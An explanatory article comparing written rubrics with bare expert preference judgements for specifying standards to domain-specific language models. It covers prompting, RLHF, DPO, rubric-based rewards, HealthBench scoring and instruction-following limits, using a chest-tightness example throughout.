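# Explicit and implicit preference specification for domain-specific language models

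## What are the two ways of telling a model what experts want?

Developers now use large language models in medicine, law, teaching and other professions, each with its own standards for a good answer. Preference specification means getting those standards into the model. In explicit specification, someone writes the standards down as criteria, which go into the model's instructions or its training. In implicit specification, experts choose between answers, rate them or edit them without giving reasons, and the model has to infer what they care about.

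A hospital can read written criteria, argue about them and change them. Making choices is quicker than writing criteria, and experts can often choose well using tacit knowledge, which is what people can recognise or do but cannot fully put into words. Which method produces the better model, and in which fields, is an empirical question.

Developers can make a "domain-specific" model by training it for the field or by configuring a general model with instructions. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, give GatorTron and MEDITRON-70B as examples of the first approach. GatorTron was trained from scratch on biomedical text, while MEDITRON-70B began as the general-purpose Llama 2 and then received further training on medical publications. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, describe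 a project that used the second approach, in which ChatGPT rewrote radiology reports for patients with no special training.

Neither kind of adaptation determines which standards a model should apply. A model can learn all of the medical literature and still have little basis for choosing between two accurate answers that give the patient different advice.

### A question about chest tightness

Suppose a 58-year-old tells a medical chatbot that their chest feels tight when they climb stairs, but that the tightness goes away at rest, and asks whether it can wait three weeks.

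Answer A is four sentences long. It tells the patient to get a medical assessment promptly rather than wait the three weeks, and it lists the signs that call for an ambulance, such as tightness that comes on at rest or does not ease. Answer B is three times as long and warmer. It acknowledges the worry and explains how narrowed arteries, acid reflux or a strained muscle can each make a chest feel tight, but it does not urge a prompt assessment or list any emergency signs. A physician would prefer A even if every sentence in B is true, because tightness that comes with effort and goes away with rest is the classic pattern of angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood.

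The explicit way is to write criteria, each a single checkable statement about what an answer should or should not do. A cardiologist might write four for this question and assign points to each: the answer tells the patient to get assessed within days (8 points), names the signs that call for an ambulance (7), explains the likely causes in plain language (3), and acknowledges the patient's worry (2). A list of criteria with points is called a rubric. Answer A earns 15 of the 20 points and answer B earns 5, and anyone can see from the marked rubric where B lost points.

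The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, apply it to language models and set four requirements for a rubric: its criteria are in natural language, they are clearly related to one another, each is separable from the rest, and a second marker could check each one and reach the same result. The last requirement is hard to meet because rubrics are written in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that this ambiguity affects whatever a developer trains with them. If the cardiologist had written "promptly" instead of "within days", and B had ended with a suggestion to mention the tightness to a doctor some time, a lenient marker might have given B the 8 points.

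The cardiologist's rubric is instance-specific, meaning it fits only this question, whereas a generic rubric applies the same criteria to every question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and their generic rubric included criteria such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. Answer B would lose a point or two for length under such a rubric but otherwise do well.

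Without the criteria, the model has only the physician's verdict that A is better. The two answers differ in length, in warmth, in how much they explain, in their advice about timing and in whether they list emergency signs. Any of these differences could be the reason for the verdict, so it supports writing shorter or cooler answers as much as it supports adding emergency signs. More verdicts help only if these differences don't always occur together. If the safer answer is also the shorter one in the next fifty pairs, the model may learn to write short answers that are unsafe. Gunjal and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on preferences picked up on length, formatting quirks and the labellers' biases.

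A bare verdict such as "A is better" also only compares the answers with each other. It can be true when A is good and B is mediocre, or when A is bad and B is dangerous. A marker using a criterion judges each answer by itself, and so can find that both fail.

The comparison can capture reasons for a preference that the rubric leaves out. The physician may have preferred A partly because B's soothing tone would lead a frightened patient to put off the phone call, and no one thought to write a criterion about that. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, describes the general trade-off. Rubrics assume that quality divides into parts someone can name in advance, so they are transparent but can miss whatever their author did not anticipate. Comparisons may keep more of an expert's tacit, overall judgement, but once a developer has combined thousands of them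 into a ranking, it is hard to say what the ranking rewards.

Ratings and edits are also implicit, although they carry more information than a choice. A rating of 2 out of 5 for answer B shows that B is poor, which the comparison did not. If the physician edits B to add a line about calling an ambulance, the edit also shows where B fell short. The model still has to infer whether the lesson is "mention ambulances", "always list emergency signs" or "do so when the symptom might come from the heart".

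### The vocabulary of training

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what text it produces. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and adjust the weights until the model produces answers like them. A hospital could have physicians write a few thousand answers like A and train a model on them.

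Writing good answers is slow, though, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as the reason developers turned from demonstrations to preferences. Each piece of data is then a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question and a label marking the one somebody preferred. For example, the chest-tightness question, answers A and B, and the label "A" make one preference pair.

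A preference pair covers only two answers, and a model in training will produce millions of others. Developers therefore commonly use the pairs to train a separate reward model, which can score any answer and learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. During reinforcement learning, the model in training writes answers and receives their scores as rewards. Its weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually consists of SFT, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, developers also penalise the model for drifting far from where it started, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from.

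Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning from this sequence. It trains the model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning can also take its scores from a rubric, but then someone or something has to grade each answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and sampled sixteen answers to each, so one pass through the questions produced about 320,000 answers, too many for a panel of physicians to grade. They used a judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion or which of two answers is better. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares the sixteen scores for each question and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

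### Form and destination

Discussions of how to tell a model what experts want often conflate two questions. The first is whether the experts' signal consists of written criteria or bare judgements. The second is whether that signal goes into the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, or into the model's weights. Vahdati and colleagues remark that some authors even use "fine-tuning" and "prompting" interchangeably, although only fine-tuning changes the weights. Someone who compares "prompting with rules" with "training on preferences" has changed both the form of the signal and where it goes, so they cannot attribute a difference in results to either one.

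All four combinations exist. The most familiar is putting written criteria in the prompt. Vahdati and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nguyen and others gave ChatGPT the American College of Radiology's guideline and had it assign the standard breast-imaging score to cases. The structured criteria seemed to improve its performance, though overestimating severity remained a risk.

Expert judgements can also go into the prompt without reasons. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made up pairs of patients competing for one appointment and had a physician decide who should be seen first. He then put 100 of these decisions into the prompts of three models and had the models use them to decide 200 new pairs. Agreement with the physician went up for GPT-4o and down for Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models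 are two years old and there was only one expert, so the result is weak evidence of what prompts can do today, but the design is a clear example of implicit specification without training. In another arm of the study, the prompt for the same task instead contained a written rule to prioritise patients by the number of quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by health) that seeing them first might save.

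In the weights, the method of Gunjal and colleagues starts from written criteria and DPO starts from bare judgements.

| | Into the prompt | Into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Written criteria** | ChatGPT works from a breast-imaging guideline, in an experiment that Vahdati and colleagues describe | A judge scores answers against a rubric for each question, and reinforcement learning favours the high scorers (Gunjal and colleagues) |
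| **Bare judgements** | The model reads 100 triage decisions by a physician before making its own (Kohane) | DPO trains the model on preference pairs (Rafailov and colleagues) |

A clinic that rents a model from a large company usually cannot retrain it freely, and may only be able to put its standard in the prompt, which it can revise in an afternoon. Training the standard into the weights takes data, computing power and some expertise, but afterwards users don't have to repeat it with every question.

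A signal can also change form before it reaches the model. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes a method that takes a brief instruction and a small set of preference judgements, compiles them once into a written specification, and adds that text to every question a user asks. The model therefore receives criteria, although the experts supplied choices. The method's developers recommend it for narrow domains, where a few principles can sum up what the preferences have in common. The reverse happens when a judge applies a written rubric to two answers and records the winner, and a developer trains on the resulting preference pair as if a person had labelled it. In such cases, it helps to classify the specification by what the experts themselves provided. If they wrote criteria, it was explicit, whatever form it took later.

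### Other things that papers call "implicit"

Researchers use the word in at least three other ways, two of which do not match the distinction between written criteria and bare judgements.

DPO has no separate reward model, but one can calculate a reward for any answer from how much more probable training has made that answer. Rafailov and colleagues call this an "implicit reward". "Implicit" here describes where the reward is found, not how people expressed their preferences, so RLHF with a separate reward model is as much a case of implicit specification as DPO. A developer who runs DPO on pairs that a judge labelled from a rubric has both an implicit reward and an explicit specification.

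"Implicit feedback" usually means behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply the term to clicks, copies and skips. They count ratings and pairwise comparisons as explicit feedback because users give them deliberately. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, record mouse movements and eye gaze. With data from 59 paid workers, they raised the accuracy of a reward model from 55% to 64%. On this usage, the physician's "A is better" is explicit feedback, but it is still implicit specification because the physician gave no reason. Clicks and glances are implicit specification for the same reason, and they are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues stress that a user who does not copy an answer may have been perfectly happy with it. For example, a patient might read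 answer A and go straight to the telephone without clicking anything.

Rubric-based rewards called "implicit" are the most confusing case. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built detailed clinical rubrics with physicians' help. One rubric, for a question about endurance sport and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives a weight of 0.08 to correctly stating that high-level endurance sport is an established risk factor. Their "Implicit Outcome Alignment" uses the rubric to give each answer a single number, and the model in training receives only that number. Their alternative, "Explicit Criteria Injection", trains a reward model to compare two answers on one stated criterion at a time. Gunjal and colleagues use the same two words for a different distinction. In their "implicit aggregation", the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark, while in "explicit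 aggregation" it checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the points.

Geng and colleagues' choice of word is partly justified, because a model that learns from rubric scores is never shown the rubric. It learns by trial which answers earn points, much as it would with scores from a reward model. But rubric scores, unlike a reward model's, come from written criteria. With the cardiologist's rubric, answer A outscores answer B because of the advice about timing and the emergency signs, and no criterion awards points for being short. All the methods in both papers that use physicians' written criteria therefore count as explicit specification.

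### From comparisons to rubrics

People were measuring quality by comparison long before language models existed. Yang and colleagues trace the method to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the machine-learning version to economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal), as well as to recent research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues took an influential step by training software agents on people's choices between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI brought the technique to general-purpose assistants in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow users' instructions. Later that year Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced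 some human labels with those of a language model that picked the answer that better fitted a principle from a short written list. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics were at first used mainly to test models. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations, scores answers with rubrics that physicians wrote. In the same year, Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into rewards for training medical models.

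In 2026, Yang and colleagues described rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision in fields where no program can check the answer. Direct comparisons between the two were still rare. JudgmentBench contains 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks. Yang and colleagues say it was the first public dataset from any highly skilled profession in which the same pool of experts gave both kinds of judgement on the same work.

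## How far do written criteria in the prompt go?

Developers usually put written criteria in the system prompt, text that a model receives before anything the user types. In *LearnLM* (2024), a report on a tutoring model, Google explains that its Gemini models give these instructions precedence over later ones from the user. A student should therefore not be able to cancel "do not give away the answer" by asking for the answer.

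A general practice could turn the cardiologist's rubric for chest tightness into a system prompt like this:

> You answer patients' questions for a general practice.
>
> 1. If a symptom could come from the heart, tell the patient to see a clinician within two days, even if it goes away at rest.
> 2. Name the signs that call for an ambulance.
> 3. Explain the likely causes in plain language.
> 4. Acknowledge the patient's worry.
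>
> If space is short, rules 1 and 2 matter most.

The rubric was for one question, but the practice has to write its prompt before it knows what patients will ask, so rule 1 covers any symptom that could come from the heart. The prompt also leaves out the rubric's points, because nobody is scoring the answer. Its last line replaces them in showing which rules matter most.

Putting criteria in the prompt changes only the model's input. A model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the patient's question. With the criteria *C* in the prompt, it draws from *p*(*y* | *x*, *C*), whereas training on the criteria would change *p* itself. The prompt makes answers that list emergency signs more probable because the model was already trained to follow instructions.

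A practice manager who disagrees with "within two days" can change it to "today", and the new rule applies from the next question on. A rural practice two hours from a hospital can use the same model with a stricter rule about ambulances, and a school can use it with rules about homework. A program can also compile such rules from preference judgements, as in *Towards Spec Learning*.

### Prompts with and without the criteria

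Many prompts tell a model how to reason but leave out what the field requires. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on six models, including GPT-5.2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, across seven tasks from cosmology, psychology and medicine. In one task, the model read the first two hours of an emergency patient's records, predicted whether the patient was at high risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within twelve hours, and explained its prediction.

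For each task, experts had agreed on criteria describing the evidence specialists rely on. The nine sepsis criteria include an age of 65 or over and a blood lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L. A judge split each explanation into claims and scored each claim 1 for a complete match with the criteria, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Claims with no basis in the patient's data also got 0. The explanation's score was the average of its claims' scores.

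The simplest of the four prompts was a request for an answer and a short explanation. Each of the others added an instruction to think step by step, question itself, or break the task into smaller questions. None of these additions helped reliably. On a task about where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery, self-questioning raised GPT-5.2-Pro's score from 0.54 to 0.66 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 0.76 to 0.51. No model scored above 0.56 on sepsis with any of the prompts.

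Havaldar and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot close the gap, but their results support a narrower claim because they gave the criteria only to the judge, not to the models. The surgical prompt contained ten worked examples with sample explanations, but no list of what surgeons look for. Lack of knowledge may not have been the problem, since OpenAI's o3 model had drafted the criteria from a literature search and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. It seems that a model can have access to a field's standard and still not apply it when the prompt offers only general advice about thinking. T-FIX leaves open whether adding the nine sepsis criteria to the prompt would have led the models to apply them.

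In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) put medical criteria in the prompt. They started from the rubrics physicians had written for individual HealthBench conversations, grouped criteria with similar meanings, and had experts review the groups. This gave 29 general criteria, such as staying faithful to the evidence in a patient's record. When a question arrives, a judge rates each criterion's relevance on a five-point scale, and the most relevant ones go into the system prompt. For example, a criterion about the layout of clinical notes is included when the user wants a note written, but not when the user wants a diagnosis.

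They report that the selected criteria improved answers with no further training, and that including all 29 every time added noise. They scored the answers with physicians' rubrics for other HealthBench conversations and for CSEDB, a separate medical benchmark. The HealthBench scores are weaker evidence because the 29 criteria came from the same collection of rubrics, so they partly describe what earns points on that test. Still, a clinic that knows how its physicians judge answers would want to put those criteria in its prompt.

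### How far a prompt moved three models on triage

Kohane, a physician, put 100 of his own triage decisions into the models' prompts. He describes his preferences as a function that takes two patients and returns 1 or 2, but he did not write the function down. Instead, the prompt told the models to generalise from the decisions rather than look for identical cases. For comparison, he ran each model on the same prompt without the decisions. That prompt asked the model to act as an experienced clinician and consider how much each patient would gain from an appointment one day earlier.

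To measure the effect, Kohane devised the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ (P_after − P_before)

C is the model's average agreement with the physician, and P is the average agreement between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. Kohane used three runs and set the weight λ to 1. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

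| Model | Agreement with the physician | Agreement between runs | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |

These are small changes close to chance level. GPT-4o's agreement with the physician rose by 0.09, while the standard deviation across its three runs was between 0.12 and 0.17. The set-up may be part of the reason. Kohane used the companies' ordinary chat websites and attached the patient data as a file, and the same model described different methods in different runs. In an earlier run, it reported fitting a statistical equation to the physician's decisions.

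When the prompt instead contained the written rule about quality-adjusted life years, agreement with the physician fell for all three models. Kohane takes this as a sign that examples work better than abstract principles. But the physician had made his decisions without that rule, so a model that followed it would often disagree with him. GPT-4o gave the same answers in all three runs under the rule, which suggests that it was applying something consistently. This gave it an ACI of 1.07, the highest in the study, even though its agreement with the physician had dropped from 0.17 to 0.09. With λ at 1, the index gives equal weight to consistency between runs and agreement with the expert, so the two parts are more informative separately.

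In another experiment, the patients came from three groups of clearly different severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the physician on all 20 pairs without seeing any examples. Kohane then changed the physician's standard so that patients with eye pain came first. Claude's agreement fell to 0.31 and stayed there after 81 example comparisons, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.25 without examples to 0.17 with them. Examples in the prompt did little to help these 2024 models follow a local standard that departed from ordinary practice, which is the kind a clinic most needs to specify. A clinic could state the eye-pain rule in one sentence, but Kohane did not test that.

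### Training a tutor to follow the teacher's prompt

Google's LearnLM team first tried to build good teaching into a model's weights, using example conversations. The team changed its approach in 2024 after consulting schools, education companies and others. It concluded that ideal tutor behaviour varies so much with age, subject, culture and product that good practice in one setting can contradict good practice in another. For instance, a revision app might give only hints, while a language app might correct every mistake immediately. Training a separate model for each product was also impractical, because of the cost and because the underlying models kept improving. The team therefore let the teacher or developer define good teaching, and trained the model to follow any teaching instructions in the system prompt.

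The LearnLM team began with SFT on conversations that each opened with a system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Vague instructions were counterproductive because they did not help predict what the tutor would say next, so the model learned to ignore them. The team then had raters label how well the model's replies followed the instruction, trained a reward model on those labels and used it for reinforcement learning, which was significantly more effective than SFT. LearnLM is thus a hybrid in which the teaching standard is written explicitly in the prompt, while raters' bare judgements were used to train the model to follow such standards more closely.

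The team mixed this data into Gemini's ordinary training. Tutors often withhold answers that a general assistant would give. Tying the tutoring behaviour to system instructions let one model do both.

To evaluate LearnLM, educators role-played learners in 49 scenarios, talking to both LearnLM and a rival model that had the same system instructions and study materials. Other educators then compared the transcripts on a seven-point scale. Across 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments, their average preference for LearnLM was +31% over GPT-4o, +11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and +13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures measure how strongly the raters preferred LearnLM, not the share of comparisons it won. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, because LearnLM was built from that model and differs from it by the added teaching data.

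The educators who had played the learners were less impressed. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two models. Those who favoured LearnLM often mentioned that it challenged them or didn't give the answer away, but one educator found it "a bit patronizing". People may find it easier to appreciate good teaching when they read a transcript than when they are being taught. The evaluation did not measure whether anyone learned more, and the team says it is unclear how well such ratings predict learning.

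Google put some of the LearnLM data into Gemini 2.0 and continued to test its main models as tutors. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with rivals such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. The published comments praise Gemini for behaving like a good human tutor and criticise some rivals for simply handing over answers. Other developers still see a case for training on teaching itself. *TeachLM* (2025), which describes a model trained on data from authentic learning, reports that Google's early attempt suffered because conversations with paid contractors pretending to be students were too noisy to train on.

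### Too many rules, and rules that conflict

Even a model that follows each rule reliably will often break at least one if the list is long. If it follows each of the practice's four rules 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent, about one answer in five breaks at least one rule, and with twenty such rules the share rises to nearly two in three.

Adding rules also makes each one harder to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time when that was the only instruction. With five other instructions, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Newer models have the same problem. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but with twenty instructions the rate was 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini.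 Models give no error message when they drop an instruction, so a clinic would find out only by reading the answers.

Researchers disagree about how many rules are too many. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) finds that all 15 models tested perform reliably only up to five or six rules, while *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) finds that performance drops distinctly in nearly all models after 15 rules. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, swap particular words for others in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 of these rules while getting 95% of the swaps right.

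The kind of rule probably explains much of the difference. Word swaps do not interfere with one another, but a rule about an answer's structure affects everything in it. In the study that put the limit at five or six, rules about structure failed twice as fast as rules about words. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance falls as their number grows. If the practice added "keep answers under 80 words" to its prompt, that rule could conflict with the rules to include emergency signs and explain causes. Elder and colleagues built a tool that scores such conflicts, so that a developer can find them before patients use the model. They also found that correcting answers after the model had written them raised the rate of following instructions by up to 7 points with two instructions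 and up to 4 with ten. Other developers have a model revise its own draft against clinical principles.

Reordering the rules does not reliably help, because some models follow the early rules best and others the late ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules, varying the rules' format and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. According to Kutomanov's summary of the results, by 80 rules almost every answer from all five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or placement. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports that rewriting the whole prompt can help smaller models, but the strongest models do not need it.

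Most of these tests use rules that a program can check, such as a word limit. An instruction like "Explain the likely causes in plain language" needs a person or a judge to check it, and judges can overstate compliance. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions at once, in which 66% of answers followed all of them according to a judge, but only 21% according to a program. Scores on more realistic prompts vary widely. In AgentIF, a 2025 test built from the instructions of real applications, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. In AdvancedIF, another 2025 test, a judge found that GPT-5 met every criterion in 78% of expert-written dialogues, which had up to 20 criteria each.

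### Rewording and long conversations

Vahdati and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can produce completely different output. Dong and colleagues measured this by giving models several close variants of each task, some paraphrased and some with a distracting addition, and counting a success only if the model handled every variant. Kutomanov reports that scores fell by up to 62% compared with the usual test, and by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model. This reduces the advantage of quick revision. A practice can change a rule in a minute, but it then has to check that the new wording hasn't altered how the model follows the other rules.

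Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, takes constraints from real conversations and checks whether models still follow them after 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. A patient who first asks about a repeat prescription and mentions chest tightness forty messages later may therefore get a worse answer than one who mentions it at the start.

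Repeating the rules helps models follow them. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, restating every instruction at the end of the input raised the share of instructions that models followed by 22 percentage points. Mittal (2026) found that when a demanding task had lowered compliance, a reminder at the end of the prompt often brought it back to between 90% and 100%. Compliance had fallen most for requirements about the end of an answer, by up to 50%, and had hardly fallen for prohibitions. The practice would do well to have its software repeat the four rules after each message from the patient, and to ask the model to put the emergency signs at the start of its answer.

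## How are written criteria turned into training?

Because models don't follow some of the rules in a prompt, a developer may prefer to train written criteria into the weights. The developer can have the model imitate answers that meet the criteria, teach it to recall the criteria and reason from them, or score its answers against the criteria and reinforce the best ones.

### Imitating answers that meet the criteria

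For SFT, an expert writes answers using the criteria, or a developer samples many answers from a strong model, scores them with the rubric and keeps the best. The training examples don't include the criteria themselves. After training on a few thousand examples like answer A, the model would list emergency signs when asked about chest tightness. Whether it would also do so for a sudden severe headache depends on how well it generalises.

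Results from training models to imitate experts' answers vary widely. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained this way scored 20.4% on HealthBench questions, while reinforcement learning with rubrics reached 35.9%. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the ideal answers that come with HealthBench. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, fell from 0.199 to almost zero. They link the drop to the examples' lack of written-out reasoning.

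*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reported the opposite result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. SFT on answers released with RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, while reinforcement learning on the rubrics raised it only to 31.9. But SFT lowered scores on other tests more than reinforcement learning did. The model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, and an 8B version lost 12 points on a science exam.

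The example answers probably explain part of the disagreement. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark on the UK government's testing software, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 0.13. An expert's answer can be sound and still miss most of a dozen criteria, and a model that imitates such answers will miss them too.

### Learning to recall a written policy

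Anthropic's Constitutional AI used written principles at two stages. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic used the rewritten answers for SFT. Then a model compared pairs of answers under a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on its choices for reinforcement learning. There were only 16 principles, and Yang and colleagues, in their work on Health-SCORE, consider them too general to catch subtle or context-dependent errors. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" gives a judge little help in noticing that an answer doesn't mention emergency signs.

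In Constitutional AI, the model learns from examples and choices that the principles produced. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, also teaches the model what the policy says. A clinic with a written policy on heart symptoms could follow the same steps:

1. Put the policy in the prompt and have a model reason about how it applies to a patient's question before answering.
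2. Have a judge that can read the policy discard the poor examples.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model by SFT on the remaining reasoning and answers. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now has to recall the policy from its weights.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, with a judge that reads the policy and scores the answers.

If a user asks about chest tightness, the trained model might reason that the policy requires an assessment within two days for any symptom that could come from the heart, and then give that advice. OpenAI used the method for safety policies, such as when to refuse a request. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons for them. Anthropic also uses this document in training.

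A policy has to cover many questions, while rubric rewards use much more specific criteria, often written for a single question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI.

### HealthBench's rubrics

OpenAI built HealthBench over 11 months with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of the 5,000 conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people trying to make models fail. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. About 39% of the 48,562 criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% communication. Most of the rest concern whether the answer takes account of the user's situation.

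*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 AI-written summaries from Google's search results. The median rubric had 12 criteria, and 30% of criteria described content to avoid. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. The rest came from 34 "consensus" criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations, such as whether an answer gives a clear emergency referral. Physicians agreed strongly on the consensus criteria.

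*GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points by hand and gave no rationale for ranking one criterion above another. One physician could reasonably give "lists emergency signs" 4 points and another could give it 8, and the benchmark provides no basis for choosing between them.

A judge, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion separately. To test how well it agrees with physicians, OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from physicians on 29,511 answers, each recording whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria it finds. If 80% of criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" is right 80% of the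 time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it never identifies an unmet criterion.

Of the judges Ye and colleagues tried, GPT-4.1 had the highest macro-F1, at 0.709. Agreement was far from perfect, but physicians also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that who was grading and which criterion they applied left 81.8% of the variation in physicians' grades unexplained. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* makes another comparison using CSEDB, the Chinese medical benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for Health-SCORE. Physicians who graded cancer cases for CSEDB reached an average macro-F1 of 0.625 against their colleagues, and the model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.601.

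OpenAI's check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it says little about how well the judge applies the thousands written for single conversations.

### Scoring the chest-tightness answers

HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points:

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

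A physician might write the rubric below for the chest-tightness question. Answer C, which is new, does everything the physician wanted but also suggests trying a relative's heart tablets, which could dangerously lower the patient's blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges prompt assessment | +5 | met | | met |
| Lists emergency signs | +4 | met | | met |
| Explains likely causes | +3 | | met | met |
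| Asks about current medicines | +2 | | | met |
| Acknowledges the worry | +1 | | met | met |
| Suggests a relative's heart tablets | −6 | | | met |
| **Score** | | **9/15 = 0.60** | **4/15 = 0.27** | **(15 − 6)/15 = 0.60** |

The safe answer and the dangerous one tie at 0.60.

An answer can also score below zero. One that only suggested the tablets would get −6/15 = −0.40. Inspect Evals keeps such scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1, whereas the scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each answer's score. The choice matters more in training than in testing, because if every negative score becomes 0, a useless answer and a harmful one can get the same reward, and training then doesn't steer the model away from the harmful one.

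### From a score to a reward

Ye and colleagues used the HealthBench score as the reward in GRPO. Suppose the model samples four answers to the question: A, B, C and a short answer D that only urges prompt assessment and scores 5/15 = 0.33. GRPO turns each score into an "advantage", which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

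The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.15. A and C each get an advantage of +0.99, D gets −0.77 and B gets −1.21. The update makes B and D less likely, and it reinforces C as much as A. Over thousands of questions, such updates would teach the model that dangerous advice is acceptable in an otherwise thorough answer.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench questions outside the Hard set, generating four answers to each question in every round. A judge checked each answer against about 11 criteria, making about 44 decisions per question per round, and grading took 70–80% of the training time. They therefore had the model grade its own answers, which cut the time per step by up to 30%.

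Training raised the model's score on HealthBench Hard from 0.147 to 0.446 with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as judge, and to 0.500 when the model graded itself. GPT-5 had scored 0.462. GPT-4.1 graded the trained models for this comparison. The choice of grader matters because weaker judges give higher scores. The untrained Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them.

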